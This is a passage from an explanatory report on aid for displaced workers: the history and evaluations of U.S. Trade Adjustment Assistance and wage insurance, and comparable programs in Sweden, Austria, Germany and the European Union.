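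Certified workers also still had to apply for help. The program therefore certified a fair share of the factory workers it was written for, but it trained only a minority of them and did not address most of the wider damage.

### Aid for communities

Diners and other local businesses needed aid that served the whole town, and the United States provided very little of it. In 1993, as part of the NAFTA legislation, Congress created the Community Adjustment and Investment Program to offer loans, loan guarantees and grants in counties that lost jobs because of the agreement. Officials took more than three years to write guidelines and start paying out money, according to a GAO report that Leibenluft cites. The program eventually received less than $45 million, while the government set aside about $220 million for training trade-displaced workers in 2006 alone.

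In 2001 GAO examined six communities that had lost many jobs to imports. It concluded that they faced fundamental problems in rebuilding their economies and that the help available was limited and short-term. The Senate passed a broader program for communities the next year, but Congress removed it from the final bill. Congress enacted a version in 2009 but had repealed it by 2012, on the grounds that it duplicated the work of the Economic Development Administration, a small agency in the Commerce Department. That agency's mission includes helping places harmed by changing trade patterns, but it has had too little money to do much for them, except for a few years under President Joe Biden.

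Three years is a long time for a town that has lost its main employer, because shops close and some younger workers leave. The funds were too small for anyone to learn whether larger, prompt aid would have worked.

### Why it lost support

Unions were the first to lose faith in the program. In 1962 they had given up some trade protection in exchange for aid, but none arrived for seven years. By 1973 the country had begun running trade deficits, and unions wanted limits on imports. That year Meany, who had called the aid indispensable in 1962, described it to Congress as "burial insurance", meaning that it paid workers after they lost their jobs but did nothing to save those jobs.

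In later decades unions still mostly fought to keep and expand the program, and they filed many of the petitions, but stopping imports remained their priority. Leibenluft adds that politicians used the program as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented job losses. If so, TAA helped some officials avoid blame, since they could point to it when voters complained about closed factories.

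Conservatives objected that the program treated equally unlucky people differently. Reagan told Congress in 1981 that it was unfair to pay more to workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition than to neighbors who had lost theirs to domestic competition. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, Muhlhausen (2013) called the benefits "overly generous" and noted that they went to a small fraction of laid-off workers. He urged Congress to let the program expire, citing evaluations that found no gain in participants' earnings.

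The usual reply was that the government had chosen freer trade to benefit the whole country and owed something to the people who lost their jobs as a result. This is a good argument for helping those workers, but a weaker one for giving them more help than workers who lost their jobs to automation. Richardson points out that workers who lost jobs because of deregulation or environmental rules had received only unemployment insurance, although those were public decisions too.

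Dorn argued in *Trade Adjustment Assistance* that the program had failed at both of its original aims, because workers used it mainly as income during temporary layoffs and unions kept lobbying for protection. This leaves open whether the aid softened opposition to trade in the places that received it.

The program also depended on trade bills. Congress usually renewed it along with the president's authority to negotiate trade agreements, as it did in 2002 and 2015, because supporters of trade needed the votes of members who cared about displaced workers. That authority expired in July 2021 and Congress did not renew it, so the program could not be renewed in the usual way.

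Few of the workers TAA helped were in a position to defend it. They came from thousands of layoffs in different industries and states, and most used the program only once. Retirees who depend on Social Security receive it for life and vote with it in mind, but a former textile worker who has trained as a nurse has much less reason to call her senator about TAA.

The program lasted a long time despite its many critics. President Richard Nixon proposed in 1973 to phase it out in favor of better unemployment benefits for everyone, and Reagan tried to abolish it in 1985. Its legal authority ran out that December, but Congress restored it four months later with support from both parties.

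TAA's defenders can also argue that officials neglected a workable program. In 1974 Congress passed a law creating a trust fund to pay for TAA out of tariff revenue, but the White House budget office refused to set it up. The Labor Department did not issue regulations for the 1981 changes until the end of 1986. States had to seek money for administration every year and so could not hire permanent staff. Massachusetts did much better under the same federal law by sending people to a plant as soon as they heard of a layoff. An official there told the Office of Technology Assessment that they carried TAA petitions in their pockets.

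The program was neglected, and its design made that easy. Because officials had to decide what had caused each layoff, an administration that disliked the program could shrink it without asking Congress, as the collapse in approvals after 1980 showed. Unemployment insurance is harder to shrink this way, since a laid-off worker qualifies whether the employer blames imports, machines or a bad year. Better administration would have helped many more workers, though not the maker of rubber heels, and even a well-run state office could not avoid the wait for certification.

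### The lapse and what remains

Under the 2015 renewal, the program became less generous on July 1, 2021, and stopped accepting new groups of workers a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023) reports that the House of Representatives passed extensions in November 2021 and February 2022, each as part of a much larger bill. The final law omitted the first extension, and the Senate removed the second from its version of the bill.

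People kept applying even though the law no longer allowed the U.S. Department of Labor to investigate their petitions. By March 3, 2025, 1,147 petitions covering 192,296 workers were pending, according to the department's *TAA Termination Fact Sheet* (2025). The department would have rejected some of these under the old rules. Its list of affected layoffs includes about 1,925 workers at Electrolux in Tennessee and 1,400 at Fiat Chrysler in Illinois.

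The program still serves people who qualified before the cutoff, but the U.S. Department of Labor says it cannot certify new workers or serve anyone laid off after July 1, 2022. According to the department, base funding was about $34 million in fiscal year 2025, down from $494 million two years earlier. The department closed its online petition system in May 2025, though it still lists a fax number and an email address for petitions. The Trump administration has proposed ending what remains of the program.

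On March 4, 2026, Representative Linda Sánchez, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to revive and enlarge Trade Adjustment Assistance. The bill would repeal the 2015 end date, let a single worker file a petition, and create a new program for communities, according to congress.wiki's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), which lists no progress on the bill since then.

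## Evaluations of retraining and wage insurance

TAA reached too few people, but it may have helped those it reached. One evaluation found that the program left society worse off by $53,802 per participant. Another found that it raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, and a third found that its wage insurance paid for itself. The findings differ partly because the evaluations studied different workers and parts of the program, and partly because the researchers chose their comparison groups differently.

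### Why participants are hard to compare with others

Suppose a factory lays off 100 people. Without help, 50 of them would soon find jobs paying $45,000 and the other 50 would end up in jobs paying $25,000. The first 50 take their new jobs without applying for training. The other 50 take a retraining course, which raises their pay to $30,000. A researcher who compared the two groups would find the trainees earning $15,000 less and might conclude that the course had harmed them, when it had raised their pay by $5,000.

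The error can also make a program look more effective than it is. If only the most determined workers finish a difficult course, they may earn more afterward because of their determination, not the course. Wage insurance is an extreme case because workers must find a job before they can claim it. Comparing claimants with other displaced workers would therefore make it look as if wage insurance had found every claimant a job.

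Random assignment avoids these problems, but Congress had made TAA an entitlement, so researchers could not deny it to eligible workers for an experiment. They looked for alternatives to random assignment.

| Method | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | Participants and similar displaced workers outside the program | The groups may differ in ways the data do not show |
| Lenient and strict investigators | Workers whose cases went to investigators with different approval rates | The result applies mainly to borderline cases |
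| Age cutoff | Workers just over and just under 50 | Other rules may change at the same age |

### Matching participants with similar workers

The official evaluation, *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), studied workers in 26 states, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006. The research firms Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates conducted it for the Labor Department. They matched each state's participants with people from the same areas who had claimed unemployment insurance after losing manufacturing jobs but were not eligible for TAA. The two groups were alike in characteristics including age, education, health, past earnings and length of service.

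TAA increased training. About 66 percent of participants took education or training, compared with 27 percent of the matched workers, and they spent an average of 49 weeks on it, compared with 6. By the end of the study, 51 percent had earned a credential or degree, compared with 21 percent of the matched workers.

The training did not raise participants' earnings. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than matched workers, although both groups worked about the same number of weeks. Of the participants who had trained for a particular occupation and had a job in the fourth year, only 37 percent worked in that occupation.

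The $53,802 figure comes from a cost-benefit analysis summarized in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012). The analysis added up the gains and losses for participants and for everyone else, converting future amounts to their value in 2006.

| | Net result per participant |
|---|---|
| Participants themselves | −$26,837 |
| Rest of society | −$26,965 |
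| Society as a whole | −$53,802 |

Participants lost money because they earned less than the matched workers, both during their average of 80 weeks in the program and after most of them had returned to work. Their extra benefits and lower taxes did not offset this. Program costs made up just over half of the loss to the rest of society. Allowances do not add to the total loss for participants and the rest of society combined, because participants gain what taxpayers lose. That total therefore consists mainly of the work participants did not do while in the program, the lower earnings of those who returned to work, and the cost of courses and administration.

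The analysis covers only four years, a short time to recover the cost of a long course. To come out ahead, participants would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the matched workers from the fifth year until retirement. This is possible, but in the fourth year they were still $3,300 behind.

The recession made the comparison less fair to the trainees. About half of them finished their courses after it began, while most of the matched workers had spent less time in training and had probably returned to work before then. A machinist who retrained as a medical technician might have found work easily in 2006 but struggled to find it in 2009.

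The result also depends on the choice of matched workers. Most participants used up their unemployment benefits, while some of the matched workers found jobs before theirs ran out. This suggests that participants may already have had worse prospects. When the evaluators compared participants only with people who had exhausted their benefits, participants were more likely to be employed by the end of the study and earned about the same. The extra earnings participants needed to come out ahead fell to $757 a year. However, this comparison may be too favorable to TAA, because the program itself gave people a reason to stay out of work until their benefits ran out.

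D'Amico and Schochet also did not count any benefit from TAA making freer trade politically possible. They say that even a modest contribution to passing trade agreements would outweigh the program's costs. That argument holds only if the aid won support for trade, which an evaluation of earnings cannot establish.

### Lenient and strict investigators

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared more similar workers by using chance differences in how the Labor Department handled TAA petitions. The department assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved more petitions than others. Two groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of receiving aid, depending on who handled their cases.

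Suppose lenient investigators approve 80 percent of petitions and strict ones approve 60 percent. If petitions are assigned close to randomly, the two groups of workers should be alike on average. If those assigned to lenient investigators later earn $10,000 more on average, and only an extra 20 percent of them were approved, the implied average gain for those extra workers is $10,000 divided by 0.2, or $50,000.

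These numbers are invented, but the result matches Hyman's estimate. Using 20 years of records on about 300,000 workers, he found that TAA-approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income while training but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years, net of that lost income. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more employment.

The annual gain disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman found this decline only in states where training was short, and suggests that the skills taught there became obsolete. That explanation fits his finding that 62 percent of TAA courses led to vocational qualifications and were shorter than typical community-college programs. But states with longer training may differ in other ways, such as having stronger economies.

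In areas with high unemployment, TAA also made workers about 30 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market and about 50 points more likely to change industries. The matching study found very little effect on moving among participants in general.

### Why the two evaluations disagree

The two headline figures are not directly comparable because Hyman's $50,000 in extra earnings excludes the cost of the program, while the $53,802 loss includes it. TAA paid an average of $10,000 a year for two years of training, plus $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits. Weighing the extra earnings against the cost of training, benefits and forgone income, Hyman estimated an annual return of between zero (breaking even) and 9.1 percent. He considers this range a lower bound, partly because some approved workers never used the program.

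The matched workers' earnings advantage in year four conflicts with Hyman's finding that TAA raised earnings substantially. Hyman followed workers for ten years instead of four, but this probably explains only part of the conflict. The gains in his data were large at first and then faded, so a four-year study should have caught some of them.

The recession better explains the difference between the two studies. The official evaluation followed people who lost their jobs over a short period just before a severe downturn, while Hyman's records covered two decades of good and bad years. Participants in the official evaluation may also have differed from the matched workers in ways that no survey measured, such as whether they already had a job offer. Hyman's method largely avoids that problem because workers did not choose their investigators.

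The two studies also measured different groups. About half of the participants in the official evaluation received income support without TAA-funded training. Some of them expected to retire, and as a group they fared worse than trainees. Hyman's estimate mainly reflects workers with borderline petitions, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. Workers with an obvious case for aid may have come from harder-hit industries and gained less from it.

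Hyman's study is the better evidence on whether TAA training raised earnings, because its comparison does not depend on who chose to participate. The official evaluation is still a useful warning that a long course can leave displaced workers worse off for years if they finish it during a recession. Neither study is enough to conclude that retraining never works or that every retraining program would be worth its cost.

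### How wage insurance worked

Wage insurance encourages displaced workers to take a new job even if it pays less than the old one. According to Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, the American government introduced a pilot in 2002 and a permanent scheme with looser rules in 2009. Accounts therefore give both years as the scheme's start.

Both versions paid workers aged 50 or over up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. From 2011, total payments could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year.

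A 52-year-old worker whose old job paid $50,000 soon finds another paying $38,000. Wage insurance pays half of the $12,000 difference, or $6,000 a year, so the worker reaches the $10,000 limit after 20 months, short of the full two years.

| Year in new job | Wage | Wage insurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $38,000 | $6,000 | $44,000 |
| Second | $38,000 | $4,000 | $42,000 |
| Third | $38,000 | $0 | $38,000 |

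The two-year period started when the worker found a job or when ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, whichever came first. If this worker had exhausted 26 weeks of benefits and then gone another six months without work, only 18 months of wage insurance, worth $9,000, would have remained. Waiting would have cost $1,000 in wage insurance as well as the lost pay.

Wage insurance makes lower-paid jobs more attractive by paying half the gap between a worker's old and new wages. Until the payments end or reach their limit, the worker's income is the average of the two wages. A worker who had earned $50,000 and would not normally accept less than $42,000 might consider a $36,000 job, because wage insurance would bring the total to $43,000. The subsidy also makes searching more worthwhile, since any job the worker finds brings in at least as much as it would without the subsidy. But people may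 settle for poor jobs and remain in them after the payments end.

### How few people claimed

Very few people used the pilot. D'Amico and Schochet report that many eligible workers and program staff did not know about it. To qualify, workers had to meet the 26-week deadline for finding a job, give up TAA training and extended benefits, and belong to a group that the Labor Department had separately certified for wage insurance.

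More people claimed wage insurance after the government relaxed the rules in 2009, but the scheme remained small. It paid just over 30,000 workers an average of about $5,600 each between 2009 and 2021. About half of eligible workers used any significant TAA service. Hyman and colleagues found that at most a quarter of the 50-year-olds who did so received wage insurance. These figures imply that no more than about one in eight eligible 50-year-olds received it.

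In *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) found from state records that 30 percent of workers aged 50 to 54 in Virginia received wage insurance. The records covered only people who had received some government employment service, which helped raise the figure.

Some workers who did not claim wage insurance were ineligible because they had not found work or had found jobs that paid too much to qualify. But in an earlier survey, only 53 percent of TAA-eligible workers knew that wage insurance existed.

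### The age-50 cutoff

Workers became eligible for wage insurance at 50, so Hyman and colleagues could use a regression discontinuity design, comparing people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with those who lost them just before. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden jump in employment at the age cutoff would suggest that wage insurance had made a difference.

A worker laid off at 49 could turn 50 before finding a job and then claim wage insurance, so the study excluded people who turned 50 during the period measured. It projected the trend among younger workers across this gap of up to 18 months and compared the projection with the results for workers over 50.

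Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could reduce employment among older workers and hide some of the benefit of wage insurance. Hyman and colleagues therefore measured the change at 50 among workers whose TAA petitions the government had rejected. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. The researchers subtracted the change among rejected workers from the change among certified ones:

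effect of wage insurance = jump at 50 for certified workers − jump at 50 for rejected workers

Two years after the layoffs, employment among certified workers was 8.8 percentage points higher just above the cutoff than just below it. Among rejected workers, it was 7.7 points lower just above the cutoff. The two gaps differ by 16.5 points.

Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four years. Over the four years, eligible workers earned a total of $18,260 more, excluding the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Both effects are averages across all eligible workers, whether or not they claimed the subsidy.

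Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers found a new job about three months earlier on average, but they were no more likely to have found one within the four years. They did not start on lower pay or work for noticeably worse employers. Employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time, so taking a job sooner may have offset the effect of being less selective.

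Workers eligible for wage insurance were no more likely than ineligible workers to change industries or move to another county, although supporters had hoped it would help people move to growing industries. The employment results did not differ clearly by sex, race, education or local unemployment.

### How much to trust the $18,260

Much of the estimated gain comes from the comparison with workers whose petitions failed. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that being over 50 had reduced those workers' cumulative earnings by about $14,000 by the end of four years. This implies that earnings among certified workers rose by only about $4,000 at the age-50 cutoff. The remaining three-quarters of the estimated gain depends on the assumption that certified workers would have suffered the same fall without wage insurance.

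Hyman and colleagues have good evidence for this assumption. Disability rules loosen again at 55, but eligibility for wage insurance does not change then. At that age, certified workers' employment and earnings fell about as much as rejected workers' did at 50. Disability insurance therefore seems to affect both groups, though this does not prove that it would have affected them equally at 50.

The gain is also surprisingly large given how few people claimed. Even if half of the eligible workers in the study had received payments, a gain of $18,260 per eligible worker would amount to about $36,500 per claimant, more than half of what ineligible workers earned over the four years. Some people may have searched harder because of the offer and found jobs that paid too much to qualify, but workers who had never heard of the offer could not have responded this way.

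The main analysis covers only the half of petitions with the most expected claims, which makes the result more plausible for those workers but less representative. Other ways of choosing the petitions gave gains of about $12,000 to $22,000. The evidence that wage insurance got people back to work sooner is strong, but how much it added to their earnings is much less certain.

The claim that the scheme paid for itself is easier to defend, because wage insurance cost so little per eligible worker. Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government saved $10,818 for each eligible worker, a little more than half through lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest through taxes on higher earnings. Payments cost about $2,970 per eligible worker and administration cost $149, so the government would have come out about $7,700 ahead. The estimated savings still exceeded the costs when they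 used only the smaller gain among certified workers, without subtracting the fall among rejected ones.

This may not hold for a national program. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for TAA wage insurance, so they could return to work without much affecting anyone else. If every displaced worker had the same incentive to take a job quickly, some would take jobs that others would have filled. Employers might also offer lower wages if they knew the government would make up part of the lost pay.

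### The Canadian trial

Canada's Earnings Supplement Project tested wage insurance by offering it to randomly assigned workers in five cities, which avoids the problem of other rules also changing at age 50. The supplement was 75 percent of the difference between a worker's old and new earnings, for two years. A worker who went from $50,000 to $38,000 would get $9,000 a year, compared with $6,000 under the American scheme, before any limits on payments.

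Yet Hyman and colleagues report that the trial's effects were modest. The sample was small, and few eligible workers received the supplement. To qualify for it, they had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and the main obstacle, according to a follow-up survey, was finding suitable work in time.

Unlike the Canadian trial, the permanent American scheme did not require workers to find a job within 26 weeks. More than 40 percent of its eligible workers who found jobs took longer than that, so the Canadian rule would have excluded them. The American pilot had the same deadline as the Canadian trial and also attracted few claimants, so the deadline is a convincing explanation for at least part of the difference in take-up.

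Another Canadian program, the Self-Sufficiency Project, gave welfare recipients a year to find full-time work and paid half the difference between their new earnings and a fixed target. Its effects on employment and earnings were similar to those of American wage insurance, and it also paid for itself. People leaving welfare are very different from long-serving factory workers, but the result suggests a generous earnings subsidy can work if people have enough time to find a job.

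TAA's other benefits might also explain the stronger American results. Eligible workers could otherwise receive extended unemployment benefits, so wage insurance may have drawn people back to work who would have stayed out unusually long. Hyman and colleagues tested this with a job-search model and found that shortening unemployment benefits from ten quarters to two reduced wage insurance's predicted effect on time out of work by at most 6.7 percent. If the model is right, wage insurance could also help workers who have only ordinary unemployment insurance. The Canadian trial is still a reason for caution, because it is the only direct randomized test of wage insurance in North America that the researchers identify.

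### Federal training and community colleges

Most displaced Americans who receive publicly funded training get it through general workforce programs, not TAA. In the best test of those programs, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), Fortson, Rotz and colleagues randomly assigned job seekers in 28 local areas to receive basic services only, basic services plus individual help from staff, or both plus access to training funds.

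In a trial that included low-income adults as well as displaced workers, individual help from staff raised earnings, but access to training money produced no detectable further gain within 30 months. But the trial tested the offer of money, not the value of the courses, and many people in the other groups found another way to train.

Studies that separate displaced workers from other adults in training programs find that displaced workers gain less. Andersson, Holzer and colleagues (2013), in *Does Federally-Funded Job Training Work?*, compared people in two states who received training with others in the same programs who did not. Training moderately increased employment and earnings for other adults but not for displaced workers. Heinrich, Mueser and colleagues (2013), in *Do Public Employment and Training Programs Work?*, found that displaced workers' earnings fell behind those of similar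 workers for several quarters after they entered the program, then caught up or moved ahead. Their gains were still smaller than those of other adults.

One likely reason is that displaced workers give up more income while they study. A young person in a low-wage job may give up $15,000 to spend a year in class, while an experienced factory worker who could quickly find a job at $35,000 gives up more than twice as much. The older worker also has fewer working years left to benefit from the training.

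Community colleges offer better evidence that the gains from retraining depend on what workers study. In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that a year's worth of courses raised the long-term earnings of displaced workers in Washington State by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. The gains from technical, mathematics and science courses were about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women. Less technical courses brought little or no gain.

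*Further Education During Unemployment* (Leung and Pei, 2020) found a somewhat smaller benefit in Ohio. Unemployed workers who enrolled in colleges and other postsecondary institutions earned less than similar workers for two years, but about 6 percent more in the third and fourth years. The gains came mainly from people who changed industries, especially those who moved into health care. TAA evaluators also found that women who trained for technical or practitioner jobs in health care did better than other trainees. Both college studies compare students with similar non-students, so some of the gains may reflect the students' ambition or better prospects.

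### Who gained, and whether office workers would

In the official evaluation of TAA training, younger participants had caught up with the matched workers by about the middle of the third year, while older ones remained behind throughout the four years. Wage insurance has the best record among workers around 50, the group for whom long courses make the least financial sense. The study measured its effect only near the age cutoff, so it is unknown whether wage insurance would work as well at 30. Younger workers might use the subsidy to start at the bottom of a new industry, or they might take a poor job when a course would have served them better.

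Hyman's results suggest that retraining can be especially useful in places with high unemployment if it helps people move or change industries. A furniture worker in a town with no other factories needs a new occupation or a new town more than wage insurance, which temporarily supplements pay only for people who find work. Wage insurance is cheaper and quicker for a worker who could already find a decent but lower-paid job.

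The official TAA evaluation draws most heavily on manufacturing workers, because the program did not yet cover services when the participants lost their jobs. The wage-insurance study included some service workers, but its certified workers averaged 45 years old, compared with 40 for displaced workers nationally. Only 35 percent were women, and half had no education beyond high school. A 30-year-old office clerk with a degree might have less trouble with a course and more years to benefit from it, but employers might no longer need workers for the office jobs she could train for.

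*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million periods of participation in federal workforce programs from 2012 to 2023, comparing trainees with similar people who received only help finding a job. Training substantially raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, though their gain was about 25 percent smaller than that of workers from less exposed occupations. Among the exposed workers, those who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training.

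These results are more encouraging than most earlier findings for displaced workers, but they rely on matching, so the measured effect of a course may partly reflect trainees' better prospects. Most of the trainees also returned to work before employers used AI widely. A bookkeeper who retrains as a payroll specialist now may not get the several years of work in the new job that one who took the same course in 2018 could expect.

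## Programs for displaced workers in Europe

TAA made workers wait while officials decided whether trade had caused their job losses. Programs in Sweden, Austria and Germany didn't require that finding, and in Sweden and Germany help could begin before workers lost their jobs. In 2006 the European Union created a fund that was much more like TAA, and it has since changed the fund's rules several times to make it easier to use.

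### Sweden's job security councils

When a Swedish company wants to cut jobs, it negotiates with the union over which workers to lay off. It then contacts its job security council, a private organization that employers and unions run under a collective agreement. Caroline Soder, who ran the council for blue-collar workers, told Apolitical, "We send our people out to the workplace." The council for private-sector office workers, TRR, dates from 1974.

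Workers can meet a counselor during their notice period, while they are still earning. Government Executive (2017) describes a 45-year-old woman whose counselor offered her money for classes, in her own field or another, and reassured her when she doubted she would find work. She soon had a job at a turbine manufacturer.

Employers pay the councils about 0.3 percent of payroll, or $150 a year for a worker earning $50,000, according to *The Swedish Job Security Councils* by TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD. Negotiators count this as part of the annual pay increase, so workers indirectly bear some of the cost. Employers pay every year, whether or not there are layoffs, but demand for the councils' help can rise suddenly. From March to May 2020, 32,000 more office workers received notice than in the same months of 2019, and applications to TRR doubled, according to Eurofound's *Job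 security councils* (2022).

More than 85 percent of displaced workers in Sweden find a new job within a year, the best result in the OECD, according to Government Executive. The OECD's *Back to Work* attributes most of this success to cooperation between employers and unions. But the 85 percent figure covers displaced workers in general, many of whom would have found work without a counselor. The figure is good evidence that displaced workers do well in Sweden, but it does little to show that the job security councils are the reason.

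Sweden's councils have lasted for half a century and have traditionally helped permanent employees with at least a year's service. In October 2022, the government built on them by extending basic support to people whose employers have no collective agreement and introducing a study allowance for experienced workers who want to retrain.

### Austria's steel foundation

Austria's state-owned steel companies cut their workforce by 23 percent between 1986 and 1988. In 1987, managers and worker representatives created the Steel Foundation, a retraining center that they ran jointly. The best evaluation of it is Winter-Ebmer's *Evaluating an Innovative Redundancy-Retraining Project* (2001).

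The companies gave the foundation money, trainers and machinery. Workers who kept their jobs gave up 0.75 percent of their pay, later 0.25 percent. Trainees deposited half of their severance pay, up to $7,100, and the foundation kept the interest. The government let trainees draw unemployment benefits for up to three years, later four, instead of one.

Trainees spent the first six weeks in small groups with a psychologist or counselor, working out a plan for a new career. The foundation's managers could reject a plan if they saw no market for it. About half of the trainees then learned an occupation and 29 percent went to a school or university. Trainees had to attend for 38.5 hours a week and stayed 18 months on average.

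Only about 12 percent of eligible workers joined. This slightly overstates participation, because Winter-Ebmer left out workers who found new jobs without claiming unemployment benefits. He suggests that the full-time commitment put people off and that some may have found the psychological assessment embarrassing. Many workers also complained that they had heard about the foundation late or not at all.

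Most trainees had heard of the foundation from colleagues or shop stewards, so a worker's chance of joining depended partly on where he had worked. Winter-Ebmer used these differences between firms to reduce the risk of mistaking trainees' ambition for the effect of the training. He estimated that the training led to 74 to 80 more days of work a year over the following five years, and to pay growth 6 to 7 percentage points higher. A simpler comparison gave 45 days and 5 points. *Coping with a structural crisis* (Winter-Ebmer, 2006), a later journal article, also reports considerable wage gains.

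Older trainees gained mainly in employment and younger ones mainly in pay. This is more encouraging than the official TAA evaluation, in which older participants were still behind after four years. But the Austrian estimates cover only the period after trainees left the foundation, so they omit the 18 months when most were not earning. They also rely on the assumption that workers from the different steel firms had similar prospects.

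The cost-benefit analysis does include the lost earnings. The program cost $66.9 million in 1998 dollars, or roughly $32,000 per trainee.

| Who bore the cost | Millions of 1998 dollars |
|---|---|
| Steel companies | 25.1 |
| Taxpayers | 21.8 |
| Trainees, mainly in lost earnings | 11.0 |
| Workers who kept their jobs | 9.0 |

Winter-Ebmer estimated the benefits at $75 million to $93 million, assuming that trainees worked more for ten years and earned higher wages for ten to thirty. If the gains had stopped after the five years he observed, they would have nearly covered the costs. The foundation continued after the crisis that led to its creation. Twelve firms took part at the start, and 58 had taken part by 1998.

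### Germany's last coal mines

For decades, German hard coal had been too expensive to compete with imports. In 2007, the federal government, the two mining states, the mining company RAG and the miners' union agreed to end subsidized production by 2018. About 33,000 people still worked in the industry at the time.

Underground miners could stop work at 50 and surface workers at 57, then receive an adjustment payment for up to five years until their miners' pension began. The federal government paid two-thirds of it and the states one-third. An underground miner who was 39 when the agreement was signed would turn 50 in the year the last mine closed, so the long timetable allowed most older miners to leave this way. RAG moved younger miners to the remaining mines or helped them find other work. It closed the last mine in December 2018, having made almost no compulsory layoffs.

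Subsidies to the German coal industry were about €2.5 billion a year at the time of the agreement, or roughly €75,000 per job. Most of this covered the gap between the cost of German coal and the price of imports, and only a small part paid for early retirement. But the two expenses are hard to separate, because keeping unprofitable mines open gave miners time to reach retirement age.

The agreement clearly achieved its aim of avoiding mass layoffs. It is much harder to tell whether the payments left miners better off than retraining would have, because every miner of the right age could claim them and there is no similar group for comparison. The payments did little for people who might have become miners later. In Gelsenkirchen, once a major mining city, unemployment is still among the highest in Germany.

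### The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund

The EU's fund helps to pay for training, job-search help and allowances after large layoffs. The workers' government has to apply for them and pay a share of the cost, which has ranged from 15 to 50 percent.

| Period | Usual minimum number of layoffs | Accepted causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to May 2009 | 1,000 | Changes in world trade |
| May 2009 to 2013 | 500 | Trade and, until the end of 2011, the financial crisis |
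| 2014 to 2020 | 500 | Trade or a global financial and economic crisis |
| Since 2021 | 200 | Any major restructuring, including automation |

The early approval process was very slow for an emergency fund. The European Court of Auditors' *Has the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund delivered EU added value* (2013) found that approval took 41 weeks on average. The European Commission, the EU's executive, took 30 weeks to assess the application, the European Parliament and national governments took seven to release the money, and the final paperwork took four. Yet the Commission had rejected only one of the 114 applications made by the end of 2012.

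The Commission replied that governments could start helping workers at once and collect the EU's money later. Some did, but others waited. When Nokia closed its factory in Bochum, Germany, in June 2008, an agency paid for by another EU fund started work immediately and placed 66 percent of its clients in jobs. An agency set up in February 2009, when Germany applied to the Globalisation Fund, placed 4.35 percent. The auditors acknowledged that the later agency had the hardest cases because the other workers had already found jobs, so the comparison exaggerates the harm done by delay.

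The auditors also found that a third of the money went to income support that governments would have paid anyway, so it relieved national budgets without giving workers anything extra. In Austria the share was 77 percent. The Commission objected that income support was always part of a package with training and other services, but allowances are now capped at 35 percent of a package.

Nobody can say with confidence whether the fund gets people back to work. Governments reported employment rates for the eight cases that the auditors examined, but had set a target in only one and had no reliable comparison group. The European Commission's *Activities of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers* (2025) reports that 51 percent of the workers helped in cases from 2007 to 2020 had jobs when the help ended, but without a comparison group, that could be a good result or a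 poor one.

The same figures are more useful for measuring what share of laid-off workers received help. The employers in these cases had laid off 216,637 workers, and governments helped 127,019 of them, or 59 percent. The European Commission (2026) gives a larger total of €727 million for 181,167 people since 2007, or about €4,000 each. This count appears to include everyone governments planned to help.

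Neither total includes layoffs for which no government applied. The European Commission's *Mid-term evaluation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers* (2025) cites a database with 514 restructurings in 2023 and 2024 that each eliminated at least 200 jobs. Governments submitted seven applications in those two years. Some of the restructurings would not have qualified, and national programs may have been enough for others, but the fund did not cover most large layoffs.

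The 2021 reform was meant to change this. Governments no longer had to show what had caused a layoff, and the average time from application to payment fell from 7.2 months to 5.5. But governments submitted only 18 applications from May 2021 to the end of 2024, about five a year, compared with about 12 a year before. In its evaluation, the Commission points to a recovering economy and subsidies that kept people in their jobs during the pandemic as reasons for the drop. It also found that 16 governments still considered the process long or complex, and that some preferred to use EU money they already had.

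None of the 18 applications lists automation as the cause of the job losses. But governments no longer have to investigate the cause, so automation may still have eliminated some of the jobs. Six applications cite only a "corporate crisis", which could have many causes.

### Help before the layoff

The latest reform brings the EU fund closer to the Swedish model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1139* (2026), in force since May 2026, lets the fund pay to retrain people whose employer has announced plans to dismiss them. The measure passed by 566 votes to 67, according to the European Parliament's *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund*.

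The employer must normally be planning at least 200 layoffs in one country. It must request the money and pay the share that the government would otherwise pay. The government must forward the request to the Commission even if it disagrees with the request. The fund can give each company up to €4 million per country a year, which would be €20,000 per worker for 200 workers but €2,000 per worker for 2,000.

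Help may still come late. A company has 14 weeks to make its request after notifying the authorities of the layoffs, and the government has three weeks to forward it to the Commission, which normally has ten to assess it. If all three used their full time, 27 weeks would pass before the vote on funding. Workers who lose their jobs in the meantime remain eligible, and a company can start the training earlier at the risk of being refused funding.

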